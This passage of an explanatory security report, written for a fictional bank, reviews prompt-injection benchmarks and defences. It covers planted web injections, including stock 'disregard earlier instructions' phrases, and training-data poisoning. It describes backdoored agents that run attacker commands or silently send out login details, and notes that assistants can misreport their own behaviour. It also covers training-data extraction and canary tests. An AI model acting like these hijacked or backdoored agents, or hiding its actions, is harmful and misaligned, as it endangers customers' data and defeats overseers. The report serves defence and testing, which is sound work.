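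PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attacking model an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against two small models. Adaptive attackers, with about 250 tries per task, did better. These are the results of the stronger of two such attacks on the same 40 tasks:

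| Model | Hijacked before PIPETTE | Hijacked after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10% |

All three models still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The 10% rate is a large improvement, but it represents only four of 40 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The attacks also came from a small model whose instructions didn't mention PIPETTE's methods.

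Results for Meta SecAlign suggest that the measured success rate depends heavily on the test. An attack by He and colleagues succeeded only 12.5% of the time, compared with 96% for Nasr and colleagues, who used a far stronger model to write the attacks and allowed more than three times as many attempts. He and colleagues also tested a smaller version of Meta SecAlign, based on Llama 3.1 8B. That version completes only 40% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it couldn't carry them out.

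AgentDojo and PIPETTE both report "utility under attack" but define it differently. AgentDojo counts only runs in which the agent does the user's task and nothing for the attacker, while PIPETTE counts a run even if the agent also obeys the attacker. Under PIPETTE's looser definition, one rival defence scored 92.5% although attackers had hijacked it in 30% of the tasks.

### Figures for current models

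Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in October for GPT-6 Sol, one of its current models. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded. Larkfield's assistant mainly faces indirect injections.

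That number can't be compared with another developer's unless we know how each developer tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and inserted injections written by its attacking model, Shade. Shade had been trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so a different model might look safer than Claude only because Shade had not been trained against it. The report warns against careless comparisons.

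A test that gives many models the same tasks is a better basis for choosing a model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* places injections in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaks data or does other serious damage. Some of its results for 22 models follow, with 95% margins of error.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
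| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Beam 1.0 | 72.9% ± 6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The choice of model clearly matters, although the test can't distinguish between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Upgrading to a newer or larger model can also make results worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor, and in *INFUSE* GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Larkfield should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

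The low figures at the top of that table don't carry over to other tests. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) also tested leading models on company work, with 147 scenarios from seven industries, and all eight models failed in most of them. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios were different and the models weren't all the same. Both results come from AI security companies, which have a reason to find attacks that work.

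The success rate also depends on the attacker's strength. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several defending models against increasingly strong attackers, and resistance fell. On AgentDojo, a standard automated attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's adaptive attack succeeded in 6 with a budget of only 25 queries. In Gray Swan's public competition, where contestants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, every model failed at least once.

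Testers have to change one thing at a time to learn what caused a difference between two success rates. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) takes this approach in an October study of 14 models, using adaptive attacks. An OpenAI figure for GPT-6 Sol and a PromptArmor figure for Gemini differ in the model, the tasks, the attacker and possibly the number of attempts, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

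### Testing Larkfield's own assistant

None of these tests includes Larkfield's tools, rules or fine-tuned model, so the bank needs its own test. It could build a copy of the assistant with invented customers and make 100 pairs by matching each of 20 everyday tasks with each of five things an attacker might want, such as sending a statement to an outside address or changing a phone number.

The testers should define success for each pair before they start, and restore the copy to the same state before every attempt, as *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does. Otherwise a false memory left by one attempt could help the next. They should judge success from the logs, because assistants can misreport their own behaviour. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* relied on server logs after this happened in earlier tests.

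The attackers should know how the defences work and see what the assistant does after each attempt. This makes the test harsher than most real attacks, but a bank can't assume its attackers will lack this knowledge. The testers should group successful attacks by technique in their report, so that 50 rewordings of one trick don't look like 50 weaknesses. They also need to run the 20 ordinary tasks without any attacks, with the defences on and then off, to find out how much the defences interfere with ordinary work.

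Adaptive tests take a lot of computing. He et al. limited theirs to 40 pairs because attacking all 420 in their larger set could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence. At 250 attempts per pair, Larkfield's 100 pairs could take 25,000 runs. If none of those runs succeeds, up to 3% of similar pairs could still be vulnerable to the same attackers, at 95% confidence, and a better attacker might succeed on more.

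### Why OWASP ranks a rarely recorded attack first

Incident records should show what attackers have done outside tests. For its August 2026 list of risks, OWASP drew on 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, according to Cyber Security News. It gave the incidents a weight of about 25% and a vote among practitioners about 75%. Prompt injection ranked first, although it would have fallen outside the top ten on incident counts alone.

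With those weights, the vote can easily decide the order. If the vote and the incident record each score risks from 0 to 100, a risk with 100 from the vote and 0 from the record gets 75 points, while one with 60 from the vote and 100 from the record gets 70. Misinformation, for example, ranks only seventh, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it one of the top threats by number of incidents.

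OWASP says the count is low partly because of prevention. That may be true of companies that restrict what their agents can do, but it is less convincing for companies that rely on filters and special prompts, which fail against determined attackers. A sceptic could argue instead that practitioners are basing their votes on striking demonstrations, and that criminals have little reason to study an AI assistant while they can get a password reset by phoning a help desk.

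The way databases sort incidents could also hide injections. If an injected email makes an assistant leak customer records, whoever files the report may see only the leak. Invicti notes that sensitive information disclosure, ranked second, is the only entry on which the vote and the incident data fully agree. Some of those disclosures may have begun with an untraced injection.

The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Larkfield's records could help if the bank counts the injections that reach its mailbox as well as those that work. Finding many blocked attempts would support OWASP's explanation, while finding almost no attempts would support the sceptic's, provided the bank could reliably detect them.

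### Injections on live web pages

People have started planting injections on the public web. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports cases in *Fooling AI Agents*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites, found by the security company Zscaler, that hid text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

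Hidden text on a web page proves that somebody tried to hijack an agent. To prove a theft, an investigator also needs evidence of what the agent did, such as a payment the user didn't ask for and a log showing that the agent had just read the page. A count of hostile pages therefore measures attempts, like a count of phishing emails sent, rather than victims.

Such counts can also miss the most dangerous pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found ten injections on live pages. Their common features included stock phrases that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions or that address language models directly. A search for those phrases will find crude attacks, but it would have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI and seemed to address a human colleague.

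Whether a planted instruction works depends on which assistant reads it. Search Engine World put a hidden instruction on a live page and gave the link to 12 consumer assistants. One obeyed and three warned the user. The test used one instruction on one page, so "one in 12" is not a general success rate. The harm also depends on what the assistant can do. If Larkfield lets its assistant browse, it should log each page the assistant reads and the actions that follow, so investigators can tell whether a planted instruction had any effect.

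## Checking training data and downloaded models for poison

A prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the assistant's context window. In data poisoning, the attacker gets material into the training data, where it can affect the model long after it was added. The model may repeat a false claim in ordinary answers, or it may contain a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

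### Where poison gets in

Larkfield's assistant could take in poison at four points.

| Where it enters | Who could place it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can publish on the web | Until the developer trains a new model without it, although later training may weaken it |
| Fine-tuning data | Customers who write letters, staff who write or edit replies, or a supplier of ready-made examples | Until the bank fine-tunes a clean copy of the model again |
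| Downloaded model | The model's publisher, or someone who uploads an altered copy | Until the bank replaces the model |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add or edit a document in the store | Until someone deletes the document and every copy of it |

The document store is the easiest to clean, because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Pretraining text is the hardest, because the bank usually can't inspect it and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

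### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, as they normally do, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set, intending to make the model write gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

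The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the text, a rate used in earlier experiments, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length, and a model trained on ten times as much text would have required ten times as many. If the number needed is fixed, a bigger training set does not protect the model in this way, and it gives an attacker more places to put the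 documents.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Larkfield therefore can't count on thousands of genuine letters to dilute a few hundred bad ones.

The study doesn't show whether its findings hold for larger models or for more complex or harmful behaviours. Its biggest model is much smaller than today's leading models, and producing gibberish is a simple, fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety rules or produce vulnerable code. The researchers also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

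Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because attackers must choose their poisoned data before anyone inspects the dataset or the finished model. This advantage helps a developer more than a bank, which normally receives the model without its training data.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described a more dangerous backdoor. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then trained the resulting models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could download and run an attacker's program.

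The tests used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that the user's own request would contain, such as a folder name that includes the target company's name. The table shows how often the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries, so the risk on a single try is lower.

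| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Planted string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a bank that tested such a model on everyday tasks would find nothing wrong.

However, 0.1% of this training set was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the planted string, the success rate for the largest model fell to 1.4%, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for a much more reliable effect, so their figure shouldn't be applied to every kind of backdoor. The rise with model size is more worrying, although nobody knows whether it continues beyond 4 billion weights.

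An attacker may not need access to the pretraining text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article, that poisoned datasets and model files from later stages of training can also make coding agents run malicious code.

### From a web comment to a training set

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* stresses that almost anyone can publish text that might end up in training data. Most of that text never gets there, though. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that comments on public web pages would get into training data. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages and ran them through the filters that one developer uses.

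Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the comments the researchers inserted, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would succeed was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements didn't work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

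The researchers also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models' output came to favour that company, but fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the bias. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the poison's effect. This may be because Hu's team planted a fixed command tied to a trigger rather than a general preference.

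### Poison that changes answers

Poisoned training data can make a model give harmful answers without any trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into a popular training set. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes the attack as a simulation. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the work was done, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8% but does not specify whether that means percentage points.

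Standard medical tests didn't identify the poisoned models. A test of general knowledge is unlikely to detect a false claim about one treatment unless it includes a question about that treatment. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) found in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that a single planted falsehood can also affect answers on related subjects, so correcting one answer may not be enough.

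Alber's team had more success checking the model's answers. Their software compared each medical claim with a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. Larkfield could do something similar for fees, interest rates and deadlines, because it has an official figure for each. Advice on whether a customer should take out a loan would be much harder to check.

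Adding a document to the bank's document store is a quicker way to change an answer. If somebody adds a forged fee schedule, the assistant may quote it the same day. The document needs no hidden instruction, so a filter for prompt injections has nothing to detect. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment that planted a backdoor through an agent's memory or document store, but there is much less published evidence on such stores than on training data.

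Larkfield should let only named employees publish documents that the assistant treats as official, and it should keep every earlier version. Each answer should link to its source so that staff can trace an error. When they find a forged document, they also have to delete summaries and stored answers that drew on it.

### Base models that steal fine-tuning data

Many companies download a model and fine-tune it on their own computers to keep their data private. This protects the data only if nobody has tampered with the model. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) introduced an attack in which a publisher alters a model's weights so that they capture examples from the data later used to fine-tune it. The researchers reconstructed dozens of these examples from models that classify text or images.

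Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, did this with models that write text, ranging from 3 billion to 32 billion weights. The tampered models scored normally on general tests, but after fine-tuning on 5,000 private examples, a secret command could make them repeat the users' requests from those examples. In a realistic setting, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the requests word for word, or up to 94.9% if they already knew the opening words. At Larkfield, 76.3% of 5,000 customers' letters would be about 3,800.

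Some of this leakage is memorisation that happens without any tampering. In one comparison, the same command recovered 9.1% of the requests from a normal model and 39.6% from a tampered one.

The publisher only needs to send requests to the fine-tuned model and read its replies. At Larkfield, the secret command might arrive in an email. If the assistant answers emails automatically, its reply could include a customer's letter.

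Zhang and colleagues tried several defences. They first asked the model for its training data in words other than the secret command. They could detect a tampered model this way because it revealed 26.7% of the requests in that data, compared with 4.6% for a normal one. But when the secret command was a string of nonsense, the same question recovered only 6.2%, close to the normal rate. Longer fine-tuning could make the leak worse. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, reduced the leak but made the model much less useful.

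The attack depends on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the user's requests as well as the answers. Larkfield can change the setting so that the model learns to predict only the bank's replies. It should still remove names and account numbers from the replies, which often repeat details from the customer's letter.

Code that comes with a model can be more dangerous than its weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, hid an attack in the code that loads and runs a model. During fine-tuning, this code found secrets such as passwords for online services and made the model memorise them. The researchers recovered more than 98% of the secrets by querying the finished model. Disconnecting the training computer from the internet wouldn't have helped, because the secrets left the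 computer inside the model.

Nearly half of the 60 leading text models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, run only with their publisher's code. Li and colleagues also got their code past the audits they tried. Larkfield would be safer choosing a model that works with widely used software the bank already trusts, and banning staff from running any code that arrives with the weights.

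Backdoors can also expose records that an assistant looks up during its work. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), four fine-tuned models handled private information normally until a trigger word appeared, then revealed more of it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment in which the trigger was the date. Once the computer's clock reached a chosen year, the agent sent out login details alongside at least 99.6% of its normal tool requests and never mentioned doing so in its replies. A bank could test such an agent thoroughly before that year and see nothing unusual.

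### When clean data brings out a backdoor

Many companies would test a new dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how that test can fail.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pass a habit to another copy of itself through subtle patterns in such output. A copy that they fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the name Michael appeared, and none if it didn't.

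In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the lists don't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation, so the habit stays hidden. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name can explain the German, and the name can come up in any conversation.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simplified formula for how much of the habit appears:

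share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poison, to 1, when they match it except for the trigger. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, the share rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

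Clean data can bring out harmful behaviour too. The researchers first fine-tuned a model only on examples of cheating on graded tasks. Under the system prompt used in those examples, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. When they made 80% of the examples clean, the rate rose to 15.7%.

The experiments used small models and covered only fine-tuning. Unrelated clean data had no effect in the German test, and the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the habit. But those conditions could occur at a bank such as Larkfield if it bought 5,000 sample conversations from a supplier and mixed them with its own similar letters. Larkfield should then test a model trained on the whole mixture, because each part could look harmless alone. It could also remove features that identify the source, such as a supplier's template or tag, because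 one might be the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest this step but haven't tested it.

### What has happened outside laboratories

Some poisoning attempts have reached public websites. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* mentions PoisonGPT, whose creators altered the model GPT-J and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who openly try to spoil training data. There is no evidence that they have changed a commercial model.

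The attack is cheap enough for amateurs. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer in Manchester, poisoned a freely downloadable model in an hour for less than $100, also as a demonstration.

None of these accounts describes a criminal stealing money or data through a poisoned model. This is limited reassurance, because a backdoor causes no incident until somebody triggers it, and even then investigators might blame a resulting leak on prompt injection or an ordinary mistake.

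### Checking where data and models came from

Larkfield can begin with provenance, a record of where each file came from and who changed it. For a downloaded model, the record should include the publisher, the version and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Comparing hashes would expose an altered copy like PoisonGPT. But a matching hash proves only that the bank has the file its publisher released. The publisher may be dishonest or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text.

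For the fine-tuning set, the bank should record who wrote each letter and each reply. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made a backdoor work more than 90% of the time. If Larkfield accepted at most five letters from any one customer, an attacker would need 18 accounts to supply 90.

An employee or contractor who can edit replies in bulk could probably do much more damage than a customer. In these experiments the attacker controlled the model's answers as well as the requests, while at Larkfield employees write the replies. A second person should therefore approve any bulk edit to the replies.

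### Looking for the poison or its trigger

Filtering removes suspicious text before training. It works best on crude material such as gibberish, but the lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment contained only numbers, and Hu and colleagues hid their most effective poison in ordinary prose. A filter must also be almost perfect if a small number of documents is enough to poison a model. A filter that removes 99% of an attacker's 25,000 documents still leaves 250.

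Another approach is to search the finished model for its trigger. Some scanners have the model generate text freely, since it may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a hidden behaviour connected to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to it, and that output wouldn't have triggered the behaviour.

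Microsoft has built a scanner of this kind and tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the scanner offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that vary. One example would be a folder name that can take many forms. Larkfield should reject a model if a scanner finds a trigger, but a clean scan doesn't show that the model is safe.

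### Comparing a model with a clean version

If the bank trusts the original model, it can look for unexpected changes in a fine-tuned version. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. The backdoor made the fine-tuned model write programs that sent web requests to the wrong address.

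Bulut also tried a less demanding comparison, running the original and the fine-tuned model on six sample tasks and summarising the differences in their output. Some of the models had adapters, small sets of extra weights that companies often train instead of changing the whole model.

| What the reviewing model read | Backdoored full models flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of changed weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
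| Summary of changed output | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The review of weights raised false alarms on only 7 of 320 clean models, but the comparison, which takes fewer resources, found more backdoors. The results are encouraging, but the main experiments used only one very small model and an attacker who didn't know about the check. When the backdoor changed only one character of the web address, the review of weights missed it all 12 times.

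Comparing two versions of a model also can't reveal poison that both share. If Larkfield compares its assistant with the model it downloaded, it may find a backdoor that came from the letters, but not one already in the download.

### Limiting the damage and retraining

Because any of these checks can fail, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does. A refund limit in the payment system works whether an email or a backdoor caused the request. Monitoring tool requests was also one of the methods that exposed SilentCall. These controls don't stop a model from giving a customer false information, so the bank still needs to check important facts in the model's replies.

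If Larkfield finds poisoned letters, it should remove them and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, so it has to keep that original and every version of the fine-tuning set. Training the poisoned model further on clean data is unreliable. In Souly and colleagues' tests this slowly weakened a backdoor, and in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* a later stage of clean training switched one off. But the strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

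If the downloaded model itself is suspect, the bank needs a different one, preferably from a publisher that didn't build on the same original model. The bank should also assume that anyone who could question the old assistant may have copies of the letters used to train it, and replace any passwords or keys in those letters.

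## Measuring what a model can reveal from its training data

A language model can leak its training data even if nobody has tampered with it, though tampering can make it leak more. Larkfield fine-tuned its assistant on customers' letters, so it needs to find out whether somebody could extract them.

### Why models memorise

A model can learn to predict the next token in most text from grammar and facts that also apply elsewhere. But no general rule predicts the digits of a customer's account number, so a model can predict them well only by storing them.

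Memorisation doesn't require excessive training. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it, stopping before its predictions on new text got worse. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. In a related experiment, memorisation began after one pass through the text and peaked when the model was best at predicting new text, so stopping the training earlier would have produced a worse model.

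*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the training data or the prompt is longer. Each relationship is roughly logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in a factor adds about the same amount of reproduced text.

Model size and repetition both affected how much training data GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested it on web addresses that appeared different numbers of times on a single page in its training data. The largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every tested address that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none. A customer who quotes an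 account number in every message of a long complaint could easily repeat it 33 times.

How much a model reveals depends on the wording of the prompt as well as its length. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports that a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, revealed 96 email addresses when prompted with the 50 tokens that preceded each address in its training text, and nearly twice as many when prompted with 200. An attacker who already has part of a private document can therefore extract more personal data than one who has none of it.

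### What extraction and membership inference prove

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised. A text is extractable if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Researchers who have the data often use an easier test, prompting the model with the real opening of a passage to see whether it produces the rest. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, cite earlier work in which many models could complete about 1% of their training data this way.

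In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tests whether it was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. The test reveals no new text, but it can still do harm. If Larkfield had fine-tuned a model only on letters from customers in debt, confirming that somebody's letter was in the set would reveal that the person was in debt. The result is a statistical judgement, so it can be wrong about any one person.

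Extraction is stronger evidence, provided the model couldn't have produced the same words by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as a 50-token match, or about 37 words. Shorter matches can mislead. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a model generate the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It succeeded about 24% as often on passages it had never seen as on those in its training data.

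Most personal details are much shorter than 50 tokens. A model can guess an email address from a person's name and employer without having memorized it, though a long random account number is still hard to guess. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) attributes much apparent leakage to such clues in the prompt and finds very little once it controls for them. A confident answer is even weaker evidence of memorization, because the model may have invented it. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), Llama 3.2 gave a precise birthday every time the researchers asked for one. An investigator has to check the answer against the training data, or ask the same questions about people who aren't in it.

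A model may have memorised a text even if attempts to extract it fail. Cooper and Swanberg's team calculated that, for some books, a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage would be enough to indicate memorisation, but nobody could make enough attempts to see that passage appear.

### The planted-secret test

*The Secret Sharer* avoids the problem of lucky guesses by planting a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. After training, the tester ranks every possible secret of the same form by the probability the model gives it, with the most probable at rank 1:

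exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log₂(1) is 0, so its exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, its exposure would be about 20 bits. At rank 500 million, where a number the model had never seen might fall, it would be 1 bit. An attacker who tries the most probable numbers first needs half as many guesses for each extra bit of exposure.

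In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data. Out of a billion possible numbers, the model gave that one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the next candidate, which differed by one digit. Someone who typed only the opening words might still not have seen it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0. But a search that tried the most probable digits first could find a planted number in about 100,000 queries.

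The researchers also tested for real secrets in emails that a US regulator had published from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They trained a separate model for each of several employees, using that employee's emails, and recovered three of ten secrets: two credit card numbers and a social security number.

Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. A phrase planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, too low for the researchers to extract it. The test can therefore also show that a model trained on private messages is fairly safe.

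### Testing a fine-tuned model before release

Larkfield can run the test because it has the model's weights and can calculate the probability of any number.

1. Write letters and replies for invented customers, each with a random nine-digit reference number. Plant some once and others up to as many times as real account numbers appear in the correspondence.
2. Fine-tune a test copy of the model on the letters and the planted examples, with the settings planned for the real one.
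3. Prompt the test copy with each planted letter, leaving out the number, and compare the probability of the planted number with those of a million random alternatives. If the planted number beats them all, its exposure is at least about 18 bits, at 95% confidence.
4. Try to extract the numbers through the complete assistant, with its filters on, using different prompts and parts of letters.
5. If numbers leak, change the data or the training and repeat the test. Train the version for release without the planted letters.

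The results depend on how the bank plants the numbers. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-weight model to classify bank customers' questions. They planted four-digit codes and always included the code in the answer the model learned to write. The maximum exposure for a four-digit code is 13.3.

| What the researchers varied | Lower median exposure | Higher median exposure |
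|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer's message showed the code | Under 1.2 (shown, 64 repeats) | 13.3 (redacted, 16 repeats) |
| Other planted codes, with 4 repeats of the code measured | 3.4 (all repeated equally often) | 13.3 (different numbers of repeats) |
| Timing, with 8 repeats | 3.7 (early in training) | 13.3 (late in training) |

The first row matters most to Larkfield. When the customer's message contained the code, the model learned to copy it into the answer. When the researchers redacted the message but left the code in the answer, the model could produce the code only by memorising it. If Larkfield removes account numbers from customers' letters but leaves them in its own replies, it could make the leak worse. Its test should include some planted letters with the code in both the letter and the reply, and others with the code only in the reply.

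The timing result applies to training that changes the weights at a constant rate. When the rate fell during training, early codes had an exposure of 8.8 and late ones 1.3. Larkfield should therefore keep its real training schedule and spread the planted letters throughout it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low result under one set of conditions doesn't mean the risk is low under another. An attacker may also be able to query more than one version of the model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that combining different prompts, model sizes and earlier versions could double the amount extracted. The bank's test should therefore include any older assistant that is still running.

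### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The GPT-2 study was the first major demonstration of training data extraction from a large language model. The researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and looked for passages that scored as far more predictable under GPT-2 than under a comparison method, such as a smaller model. They selected 1,800 candidates, checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help, and found that GPT-2 had memorised 604. Of these, 46 were non-news passages containing people's names, and 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals.

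That was a tiny fraction of GPT-2's training data, and GPT-2 was a research model with no safeguards against extraction. ChatGPT seemed much safer at first. When Nasr and colleagues tried a standard attack on the GPT-3.5 model behind it in 2023, only 0.02% of the output was copied from web text they could check.

They then found that asking the model to repeat certain words endlessly could make it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text about 150 times as often as before. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 and estimated that a larger budget could yield about a gigabyte of text.

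Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs from the attack and found memorised personal details in 16.9% of them. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The details came from the public web, but Larkfield's letters have never been public, so a similar leak of them would do more damage.

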